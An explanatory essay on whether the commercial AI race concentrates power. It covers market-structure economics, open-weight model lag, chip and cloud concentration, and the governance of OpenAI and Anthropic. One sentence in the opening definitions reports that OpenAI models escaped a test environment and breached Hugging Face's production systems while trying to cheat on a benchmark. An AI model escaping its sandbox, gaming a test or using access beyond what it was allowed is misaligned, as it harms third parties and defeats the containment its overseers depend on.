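# Is the AI race concentrating power in private hands?

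## What is the worry, and what would such an outcome look like?

The AI race is the competition among companies, and among states through those companies, to develop more capable artificial intelligence first. The leading companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In September 2026 President Donald Trump announced a voluntary safety pact with the industry after meeting its executives. TechSpot reported in *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) that the guests included leaders of those three firms, along with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

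Many Americans describe the race among states as mainly a contest between the United States and China. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is yet committed to the same goal. They see three dangers in racing: a rival reaches the goal first, the rivalry sets off a war, or humanity loses control of systems far more intelligent than itself.

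Even if the United States wins the AI race, no war breaks out, and the AI obeys its owners, power could still become concentrated. The worry is that very few people would own the AI and give it orders, that nobody could hold them to account, and that the race would have helped put them in that position.

### What the terms mean

An industry is concentrated when a few firms hold most of its sales, computing power or capability. Economists often measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. One firm with the whole market scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the index for frontier model use near 1,150, which is equivalent to almost nine equal firms and well below US agencies'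 threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. The market for the machines that print the most advanced chips scores 10,000 because one company makes them all.

Extreme power concentration means that a small group makes the important decisions about society and nobody else can effectively check it. A very high score on that index is not enough to establish this. For example, a dozen people might control AI systems that run the army, the tax office and the news, with no court or electorate able to overrule them. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, start from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get one's way even against resistance. Their definition has three parts: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power; they use that power to severely disempower a majority of people; and the new order becomes so entrenched that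 nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A monopoly seller of AI would have plenty of market power but would not meet this definition if parliaments could still tax, regulate or break it up.

Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard or impossible to reverse, but people use the word on very different scales. It can mean that leaving is expensive, as when a hospital has built its software around one company's model and cannot afford to switch. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter backed by technology firms, warns about customers stuck with a single provider in this way. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on routes to lock-in, reserves the term for features of the world that stay stable for centuries, millennia or longer. A dictatorship whose automated army keeps enforcing the founder's wishes long after the founder dies would qualify.

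Concentration of power is distinct from two other dangers of AI, misalignment and misuse. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. At the extreme, misalignment could lead to AI takeover, where AI systems gain control over society. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance to design a biological weapon.

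*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can shift power among people even when it behaves exactly as its operators intend, so power can become concentrated without any malfunction. Concentration is harder to distinguish from misuse. A leader who used AI in a power grab, taking control of an institution by illegitimate means, would be misusing it by any ordinary standard. The two worries differ mostly in who has the AI. People who worry about misuse tend to fear what outsiders could do with powerful AI, while people who worry about concentration fear what insiders could do if only they had it.

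### How power is spread today

The world's income is currently far from concentrated in one country or company. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. The country figure is rounded, since the United States earns almost exactly a quarter. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in $680 billion, or about 0.6% of a world GDP of $110 trillion. That overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes the cost of the goods it buys, while GDP counts only the value a firm adds. To earn half the world's income, a company of Walmart's size would have to grow about 160-fold while the rest of the world economy stayed the same size.

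Political power is less evenly spread than those figures might suggest. 80,000 Hours counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections and more than two billion in electoral democracies. Income is also only a rough proxy for power, since an army gives whoever controls it power without earning any income.

### Who would be in control

People who warn about AI and concentrated power often run three outcomes together.

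One possible outcome is control by a company. The owners or executives of a frontier developer would use its systems to make or dictate decisions that now belong to governments. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, raised this possibility in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted in January, placing AI companies just after authoritarian governments as "the next tier of risk". The companies control large data centres and have the greatest expertise in using the models, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to manipulate.

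Another possible outcome is control by officials who command the companies' AI. A president, a ministry or a security service gives the orders, and the firm that built the system may not have wanted to hand it over. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, sees the beginnings of this in the United States. By its account, Trump has taken control of the release of new frontier models without explicit authority from Congress, deciding which standards they must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have them. This is a political opponent's reading, and delaying a product gives officials much less power than commanding it. Still, the complaint concerns officials, rather than a technology firm, taking power without a legislature's consent.

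The third outcome is joint control by a government and AI companies. Their interests can become so closely aligned that neither checks the other, which is known as state-corporate alignment. 80,000 Hours gives an invented example that involves no coup. Fearing China, the US government consolidates AI development under a council of officials and executives. The leading company, "Apex AI", gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking an Apex merger, economic models generated by the council predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, imagined a more mundane version, in which the three largest AI corporations sell their data to a government that uses it for surveillance.

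"Privatised" is a fair description of the first outcome, because unelected people would hold powers that used to be public. It also fits the combined outcome, because private owners would share those powers and help decide how to use them. The word only partly fits control by officials. The power would formally stay in public hands, perhaps more firmly than before, and the companies might be among the losers. But its use would be private if the officials governed for their own ends and no court, legislature or election could restrain them. The distinction matters in practice because, as 80,000 Hours warns, stronger government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so.

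### The argument as a chain of claims

The case that a commercial race leads to lasting, unaccountable rule runs through five claims:

1. Competition at the frontier leaves only a few firms.
2. One of them gains a decisive lead, with AI so much more capable that its rivals together cannot check it.
3. Control of that AI becomes political control.
4. Governments fail to prevent this, or take part in it.
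5. The result lasts.

A chain of claims like this is weaker than it seems on a quick reading. If each of the five claims had a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 3%. But that calculation assumes that every claim is necessary, and some are not.

The decisive lead is the clearest case, but power could also concentrate without one. Three or four firms with similar models could dominate as a group by dividing up markets or lobbying together. Automation could also lower the value of human labour and move income towards the owners of capital, which is one of the mechanisms that 80,000 Hours describes. Having many competitors would offer little protection if one of them set off an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid progress driven by AI doing the research that improves AI, and left the others behind. The number of companies would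 also hardly matter if officials commanded every company's AI.

The step to political control, however, is hard to leave out, because without it the outcome is some extraordinarily rich firms. That is a serious problem, but an old one that governments have tools to address. The failure of checks is just as hard to leave out, though which checks have to fail depends on who is taking control. A company has to get past the government, whereas officials have to get past the courts, the legislature and the voters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Most people with power today, including electorates and the press, stand to lose from extreme concentration, so there is some reason to expect them to resist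 it. 80,000 Hours counts this among the reasons why power might stay spread out.

Stead and Hobbs include permanence in their definition, while 80,000 Hours treats it as a likely consequence, arguing that people with that much power would use AI to entrench themselves. If they failed to do so, a decade of unaccountable rule could still do terrible damage, but a society might recover.

Dropping the two claims about the market and keeping the other three at even odds gives one in eight instead of about one in thirty. That is probably too high in turn, because a firm with several strong rivals would find the political step harder. The odds are invented, but the fourfold gap between the two answers comes entirely from the claims about market structure, the part of the argument that the race affects most directly.

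### Compared with what?

Anyone who says the race raises the risk is comparing it with some alternative, and people have at least three different alternatives in mind.

The mildest outcome is a slower race among the same companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside each frontier developer, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation for the same purpose and rejected a full stop as neither feasible nor desirable. Amodei's stated reasons are mostly misalignment and misuse, but extra time would also help legislatures and courts keep up. However, a slower race might just keep the companies in their current order. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that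 commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company is currently winning and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

A second alternative is a centralised project, a single national or international effort that replaces the competing developers. Compared with that, the race seems to spread power, since several firms hold the technology instead of one body. But a sole developer would feel less commercial pressure to cut corners on safety. Centralising can also coexist with racing, since the Manhattan-style programme recommended to Congress could end the race among American companies but intensify the one between states.

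The third is a field with more competitors of more equal strength. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are one way to create it. Compared with such a field, today's race among a handful of very well-funded developers seems to concentrate power, even if a wider race were just as fast.

These comparisons can have different results. The race could easily be worse for the distribution of power than a field of twenty equal competitors, but better than a single state project. A slower race might fall somewhere in between or make little difference.

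### Who is worried, and about how much

Researchers on catastrophic risk, such as those at 80,000 Hours, worry about the most extreme outcome, in which almost everyone loses any meaningful say over the future. They also expect, or at least take seriously, AI that could replace most human work. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people trying to reduce this particular risk.

Antitrust and democracy scholars start with the power technology firms already have. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that AI entrenches the largest firms and takes choices away from the public "whether or not the technology even works well". Its claim that AI had no profitable uses has held up poorly (Karpf credits Anthropic with two profitable quarters in a row), but its argument about power does not depend on that claim. Zuckerman, in *AI’s railroad to corruption*, fears a return to the Gilded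 Age, the late nineteenth century in the United States, when railway and industrial fortunes corrupted democratic politics. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a human-rights analysis of the European Union, uses a still milder standard, under which concentrated power is at its worst when people cannot understand a decision, negotiate its terms, change providers or obtain a review. A worker whose employer's software sets the shifts can be in that position today, even though no one is close to ruling the world.

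When advocates of open AI warn about concentrated power, they mostly mean something closer to ordinary market power. The 25 signatories of the open-weights letter, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Mozilla, want competition to keep the gains of AI from being "concentrated in a few hands". Several signatories are themselves very large companies, and Nvidia sells chips to the people who would run the open models. Anthropic, which Axios calls the industry's clearest public sceptic of open weights at the frontier, also has a commercial stake, since it sells access to closed models. It objects that a developer cannot recall or update a model once its weights are public.

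These groups' worries depend on different steps in the chain. The open-weights signatories' worry depends only on the market leaving customers with too few suppliers. The antitrust critics' worry also depends on governments being too weak or too friendly to intervene. Only the catastrophic-risk researchers' worry depends on a political takeover and a permanent outcome as well, and those claims have the least direct evidence.

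## Does competition spread frontier AI among many firms or leave it to a few?

Competition normally brings new firms into a market, but an AI race might leave only a few because of what a company must spend before it sells anything. Training a frontier model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and the company cannot get the money back if the model fails, which makes it a sunk cost. The larger this cost is relative to the market, the fewer firms can earn it back.

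### How many firms can a market support?

A standard model makes this exact. Suppose customers spend a total of S on AI over the life of one generation of models, whatever the price, and each developer pays a fixed cost F to take part. The products are identical and cost the same to run. Each firm decides how much to sell while taking its rivals' sales as given, which economists call Cournot competition. With N firms, each gets S/N in sales and keeps a fraction 1/N of that after running costs, because margins shrink as rivals multiply. Each firm therefore earns S/N² towards its fixed cost. New firms enter for as long as that exceeds F, and entry stops when the two are equal:

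N = √(S/F)

If total sales (S) are 100 and each firm spends 4 (F), the market has five firms. Each sells 20 and keeps a fifth of that, which equals the 4 it spent. If F rises to 25, only two firms remain, each selling 50 and keeping half. The number of firms grows with the square root of S, so the market has to quadruple to make room for twice as many firms.

AI companies break several of these assumptions. Their products differ, which weakens price competition and allows more firms to survive. But they may also compete harder on price than the model assumes. In the extreme case, known as Bertrand competition, sellers of identical products undercut each other until the price covers only running costs. No firm then recovers F, and eventually only one can survive. Although a price war is good evidence of current competition, it is therefore a poor guide to how many firms will remain. The model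 also assumes that developers must cover their costs from AI sales, whereas Amazon or Alibaba can fund AI development from other businesses, and investors can cover a start-up's losses for years.

### When firms choose how much to spend

So far, F has been set by technology. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, the economist John Sutton considered what happens when firms choose it themselves. A company can spend more on research, improve its product and take its rivals' customers, so the rivals have to spend more too. Each improvement is worth more in a bigger market, so spending rises as the market grows. Revenue that could have supported new firms instead funds higher spending by the existing ones.

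In *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, Ford and Stern (2011) put numbers into Sutton's model. In their example, it costs 101 to enter, and firms start competing on quality once the market reaches about 1,000, when it holds roughly three firms. If the cost stayed at 101, a market of 10,000 would have room for ten firms. With quality competition, it has room for between two and three, each spending about 1,400. The number stays below three however much larger the market gets.

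The number of firms that survive depends on how quickly the returns to spending on quality diminish. In that example, the cost of quality rises with its square. If it rose with the tenth power, so that doubling quality cost about a thousand times as much, a market of unlimited size would support nearly seven firms. For AI, the main question is whether customers will keep paying for better models or settle for ones that are good enough. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, both are happening, as the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and cheap open models take over tasks once they can do them.

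Sutton's result is the strongest economic reason to think that racing itself concentrates the industry. In Sutton's model, training is expensive partly because each firm is trying to outdo the others, not only because of physics and the price of chips, so weaker rivalry could leave room for more firms. But the result sets only a minimum level of concentration, which in these examples is a handful of firms rather than one. A single dominant developer would need some further cause, such as a lead from automated research.

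Customers may even benefit as the field narrows. Ford and Stern found that quality relative to price kept rising after the number of firms began to fall. A competition authority that looked only at quality and price might therefore see no reason to object.

### The count of developers since 2023

The first draft of *Concentrating Intelligence*, the main economic study of this market, described an industry in September 2023 with one clear leader, OpenAI, whose GPT-4 was well ahead. The revised version (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) found "fierce competition". Sixteen labs had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users pick the better of two answers. The top model would beat the second-ranked one only about 55% of the time, and the fourth about 58%. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

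Prices fell too. OpenAI cut its price for a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading labs were barely covering their running costs. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition. They also noticed that OpenAI tended to release an update shortly after a rival took the top spot, the sort of contest Sutton described.

They still expected pressure towards concentration. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of the study for a general audience, lists several sources of it. The computing power used for frontier models had grown about 4.1-fold a year for 15 years. By 2024 a training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and many projections put the cost at a billion or more within a few years. One model can serve many industries, so a developer can spread that cost widely. Users who grow used to one system may not bother to switch.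 A popular model also yields more user data, which helps improve the next one. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that this last advantage is becoming real, because training directly on user feedback may be the first technical area where closed labs can dominate.

By late 2026 a few firms led the field, with many others close behind. Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models and many more of open-weight ones. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu among those releasing weights. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, The Next Web reported that month, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December.

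Korinek and Vipra also put four labs in their top group in 2024. If computing power kept growing at the earlier rate, the largest training runs became about 17 times bigger in the meantime. Sutton's model would predict this combination of a far more expensive contest and no more firms at the top. Still, the evidence is thin, because the two counts were made two years apart by different people using different criteria. The field is also a good deal more competitive with four leaders than it was with one in 2023.

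### How far behind are the others?

Second-tier developers restrain the leading ones only if they stay close behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time between its release and that of the first public closed model with the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release.

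Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag but estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open software, and small errors in either growth rate would change that estimate a lot.

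Estimates of the lag depend more on the test than on who does the analysis. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer figure is probably more accurate. All these estimates also leave out models that the leading labs have built but not released, so the gap between Moonshot and Anthropic could be well over the 64 or 93 days.

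For an ordinary customer, even ten months is a short wait. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on a widely used index on 1 September 2026, and open models held the next four. The best open model trailed the leader by three points and cost 60% as much. A closed developer that doubled its prices would therefore lose a lot of business.

Open weights also change the entry formula. A firm that downloads a model and sells access to it pays almost nothing for training, so its F is close to zero and many such firms can survive. But someone must pay for the original training, often a company with other reasons for doing so, and this kind of competition lasts only as long as it suits that company. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could give away its Llama models because it makes its money from advertising, and that the licence excluded its largest rivals by barring companies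 with 700 million or more monthly users.

### Chips, clouds and who owns a share of whom

The picture is much more concentrated further down the supply chain. Akimitsu applies the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to each layer:

| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
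| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

AI development could remain less concentrated than chip packaging despite these figures. A near-monopolist that sells to every developer on the same terms does not reduce the number of developers. Akimitsu argues that even a large rise in an input's price would barely change the cost of the final product, because each input is a small share of that cost. The danger is that a supplier, or the government with authority over it, cuts off some customers.

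Cloud companies have more reason to favour particular developers, because the biggest ones own developers or large stakes in them. Google owns DeepMind, Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes these groupings as coalitions in which the developer is the junior partner. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, has said that three companies control two-thirds of the country's cloud computing capacity, though the industry's concentration index looks modest. The AI Now Institute says Amazon, Microsoft and Google also have better access to data, customers and talent than smaller cloud companies do.

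Kshirsagar's description may understate the junior partners' bargaining power. A developer with a leading model can look for money and computing power elsewhere, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete fiercely. The coalitions reduce the number of independent developers more than the number of rival camps. They matter most to a newcomer, which may have to rent its computers from the part-owner of a competitor. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* makes the related point that a customer can choose among several models and still depend on one cloud provider.

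### What if the boom ends in a bust?

Racing could also concentrate the AI industry by bankrupting some of the firms in it. In the nineteenth century, according to EconoFact, American railway companies borrowed heavily to lay track before their rivals did. When investors stopped buying their bonds, many of the companies failed and took down one of the biggest banks in New York, which led to the panic of 1873. There were three such booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, according to Fortune (2026), and construction spending in the early 1870s peaked at nearly 5% of GDP. Financiers such as J.P. Morgan reorganised and combined the bankrupt lines, and by the early 1900s, according to Kshirsagar, seven groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track.

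Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a similar crash in AI could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The falling prices and frequent releases of the past two years would then be a stage on the way to concentration. This mechanism requires only a shock that some firms survive and others don't, whereas Sutton's depends on customers wanting ever better models.

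Fortune notes that until recently Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon paid for much of the AI boom out of enormous profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic had comparatively modest revenues and relied on raising capital. West (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that the industry was increasingly using complex and opaque financial instruments. If lenders lost confidence, a developer without a profitable business behind it would be the obvious takeover target.

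Kshirsagar finds the same sequence as in railways in two other industries: electricity, after Samuel Insull's utility empire collapsed in 1932, and telecommunications after 2000, where WorldCom went bankrupt and Verizon later absorbed it. But all three industries owned physical networks that were hard to duplicate. A farmer in Iowa might have had only one railway within reach, whereas a business can switch to an AI supplier on another continent. Model weights that people have already downloaded would also remain usable if their developer went bankrupt, and Kshirsagar suggests that open models could be the useful thing this boom leaves behind.

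Short-lived hardware makes it even harder for newcomers to catch up. Track from the 1880s was still earning money in the 1920s, but Kshirsagar gives AI chips a useful life of only one to three years. A start-up that bought a failed data centre cheaply could not use it to catch up with companies running the latest chips. But the chips' short life also weakens the survivors' hold. A railway baron could own a route for decades, while a dominant AI company that stopped buying chips would lose its advantage within a few years. Longer-lived assets such as power connections may also go to other buyers. In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) expects a crash to offer cheap assets to utilities and infrastructure funds.

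The analogy also fits less well once China is included. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that Chinese developers draw on both state and private money and could survive a crash better than American ones. American tech giants are unlikely to be able to buy them. A crash might therefore leave the United States with only two or three frontier developers, but the world with nearly as many as before. That would still be serious for anyone worried about who will control AI within the United States.

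Consolidation would not necessarily slow AI progress. Creanza studied the wave of American mergers that followed the depression of 1893–1897 and found that it sped up breakthroughs in fields close to the scientific frontier, such as chemistry and electronics, but slowed them in others. Overall, the mergers increased breakthroughs by 13% between 1905 and 1940. AI is also very close to the scientific frontier.

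Prices could also stay low without a crash. Ma (2026), in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*, reports a sceptic's warning that the companies building the largest data centres face high costs, intense competition and small margins. Such competition would benefit customers at shareholders' expense, but the small margins would attract few new firms.

### Market share and political power

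Market share is a poor measure of political power. Only one company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, yet governments use export controls to decide which countries can have them. Economists are wary of inferring even market power from market share. Akimitsu cites the warning that a firm's share may rise simply because it is better than its rivals, so it matters why a market became concentrated.

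The railways, by contrast, were numerous, quarrelsome and often close to bankruptcy, yet they had great influence in Washington. Companies that compete for customers can still want the same things from a legislature. Derek Thompson's interview on the railways describes how they created modern political lobbying and did favours for politicians, whom they called their "friends". They did this during the boom-and-bust decades, well before seven groups held most of the track.

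A firm's power depends at least as much on the size of the AI market as on its share of it. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that generative AI was a $3 billion business in 2023, too small for even a monopolist to dominate a large country. They also consider a future in which AI can do any cognitive task, making the market for AI models effectively the whole economy. A company with a tenth of that market would be far more powerful than a monopolist in 2023, and would have more to protect. Akimitsu draws on the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can use to defend its market position.

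Customers' dependence on an AI supplier is a better guide to its power than its market share. If a tax office has built its systems around one model and cannot replace it, the supplier has some hold over the state even with 10% of the market. A supplier with 60% has much less hold if its customers can switch to another in an afternoon.

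## Has the need for capital weakened public-interest control of AI companies?

When a government office depends on an AI supplier, it matters who controls that supplier. Shareholders normally elect a company's board, and the board appoints the chief executive. At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, one or two founders hold enough votes to decide those elections themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic each set up a separate body to protect the public interest, and both have since had to raise far more money than donors could provide.

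### Founders with extra votes

Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta but casts about 60% of the votes, because nearly all of his shares carry ten votes each and ordinary shares carry one. Out of every 100 shares, his 13 carry about 130 votes and everyone else's carry 87, so he can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, through a similar arrangement. Neither is chief executive, but together they can replace the directors who appoint one. Elon Musk's xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. Musk held about four-fifths of SpaceX's votes before it went public in June, raising $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

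After Google bought the AI lab DeepMind in 2014, the lab's founders spent years negotiating for legal independence, partly because they thought no single company should control the technology they hoped to build. They had little leverage because Google was covering the lab's losses, and the talks failed in 2021.

### OpenAI, from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as an attempt to keep any one company from controlling powerful AI. Its founders, among them Sam Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, feared that Google would develop it first. They set up a nonprofit, which has no shareholders and must use its assets for its charitable purpose.

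By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power, and they discussed adding a for-profit company. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. In an email that came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever objected that this could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence, when OpenAI was meant to avoid an AI dictatorship. In the same email, he questioned why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive. Musk left the board in early 2018. Both sides had accepted that OpenAI needed the money, but they split over who would run the company that raised it.

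In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Donors had given about $130 million since 2015, whereas Microsoft invested $1 billion within months of the change. The nonprofit kept all its legal authority, but OpenAI now relied on one partner for money and computers, and its staff held stakes that grew with the company's value.

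OpenAI's board tested its authority on 17 November 2023 by dismissing Altman, who it said had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft offered to hire them. The staff revolt and pressure from investors brought Altman back four days later, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

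OpenAI's directors had all the legal power they needed but still lost the dispute with Altman. Capital mattered because a frontier developer is worth little without its staff and its computing supplier, and both sided with him. Employees also stood to gain from a pending share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, though many may have trusted Altman more than the board. An independent review attributed his dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns, so investors did not overrule a safety decision.

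A year later, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's legal control as well, leaving it with only part ownership. The company would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI said it needed the change because investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, the main investor in the next funding round, could cut its contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

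OpenAI abandoned the plan to end nonprofit control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charitable assets. It completed a revised restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, came out of it with these terms:

| | 2019 terms | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit's board governs the company | The Foundation appoints and removes every director |
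| Claim on profits | Everything above the investors' caps | 26% of the shares, and more if the share price rises over tenfold in 15 years |
| Directors' duty | The mission comes first | Balance mission and profit, but consider only the mission on safety and security |
| Model releases | No separate safety committee | A Foundation committee can halt a release |

The Foundation's biggest loss was its claim on very large profits. In a hypothetical case where OpenAI was worth $10 trillion and the investors' caps totaled $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have been entitled to $9 trillion under the old terms. A 26% stake would be worth $2.6 trillion before any extra shares. The loss is greatest if AI makes one company enormously rich, which is the outcome the caps were meant to address. OpenAI can reply that investors might not have funded the company on the old terms, and that 26% of a leading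 developer is worth more than all the profit above the caps at a failed one.

The Foundation's formal powers over the company look strong, but many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Two directors are partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the safety committee has to intervene if it disagrees.

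The cost of competing led the founders to consider a for-profit company in 2017 and brought in investors in 2019. In 2023 it made the board dependent on the people who opposed it, and in 2025 it led the nonprofit to give up most of its claim on exceptional profits. The nonprofit kept control of the board that year largely because two public officials could have objected if it had given that up too.

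### How Anthropic's trust works

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it too is a public benefit corporation. Its equivalent of the Foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The stock carries no claim on profits.

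The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, though one of those seats needs an additional approval, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant at the time of the offering. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. They must give advance notice to the board's nominating committee, whose members include Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put her on the committee.

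The founders received their own special share when the company went public. It belongs to an entity made up of the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that issuing more stock cannot dilute the special share. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together the seven hold roughly a tenth of the company this way. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the special share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears if the entity has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

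Anthropic's offering took power mainly from outside investors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), shortly before the offering common shareholders elected two directors, investors with preferred shares elected one, and the trust elected four. Afterwards the trust still elected four, but the founders were guaranteed a majority in the vote for the other three. In early October one of the trust's seats was empty, which left three directors elected by the trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. A trust can therefore lose its majority simply by being slow to fill a vacancy.

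The trust has other limits. Trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as the newsletter Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. The trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

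It is less clear who can overrule the trust. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In October 2026, loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have a class of stock that votes only on certain limited matters.

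If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can overrule Anthropic's trust resemble the coalition of chief executive and staff that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Anthropic's employees might use that power to defend the mission against bad trustees. But they also own stock, so they would face the same financial temptation as other shareholders.

### What going public changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had raised $93.5 billion, and that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies had bought another $26 billion of stock without general voting rights. OpenAI, then worth $852 billion, filed confidentially for its own offering in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It was still private when Anthropic listed. Regulators can review a draft in a confidential filing before the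 public sees it, so outsiders cannot yet read how OpenAI would describe the Foundation's control to investors.

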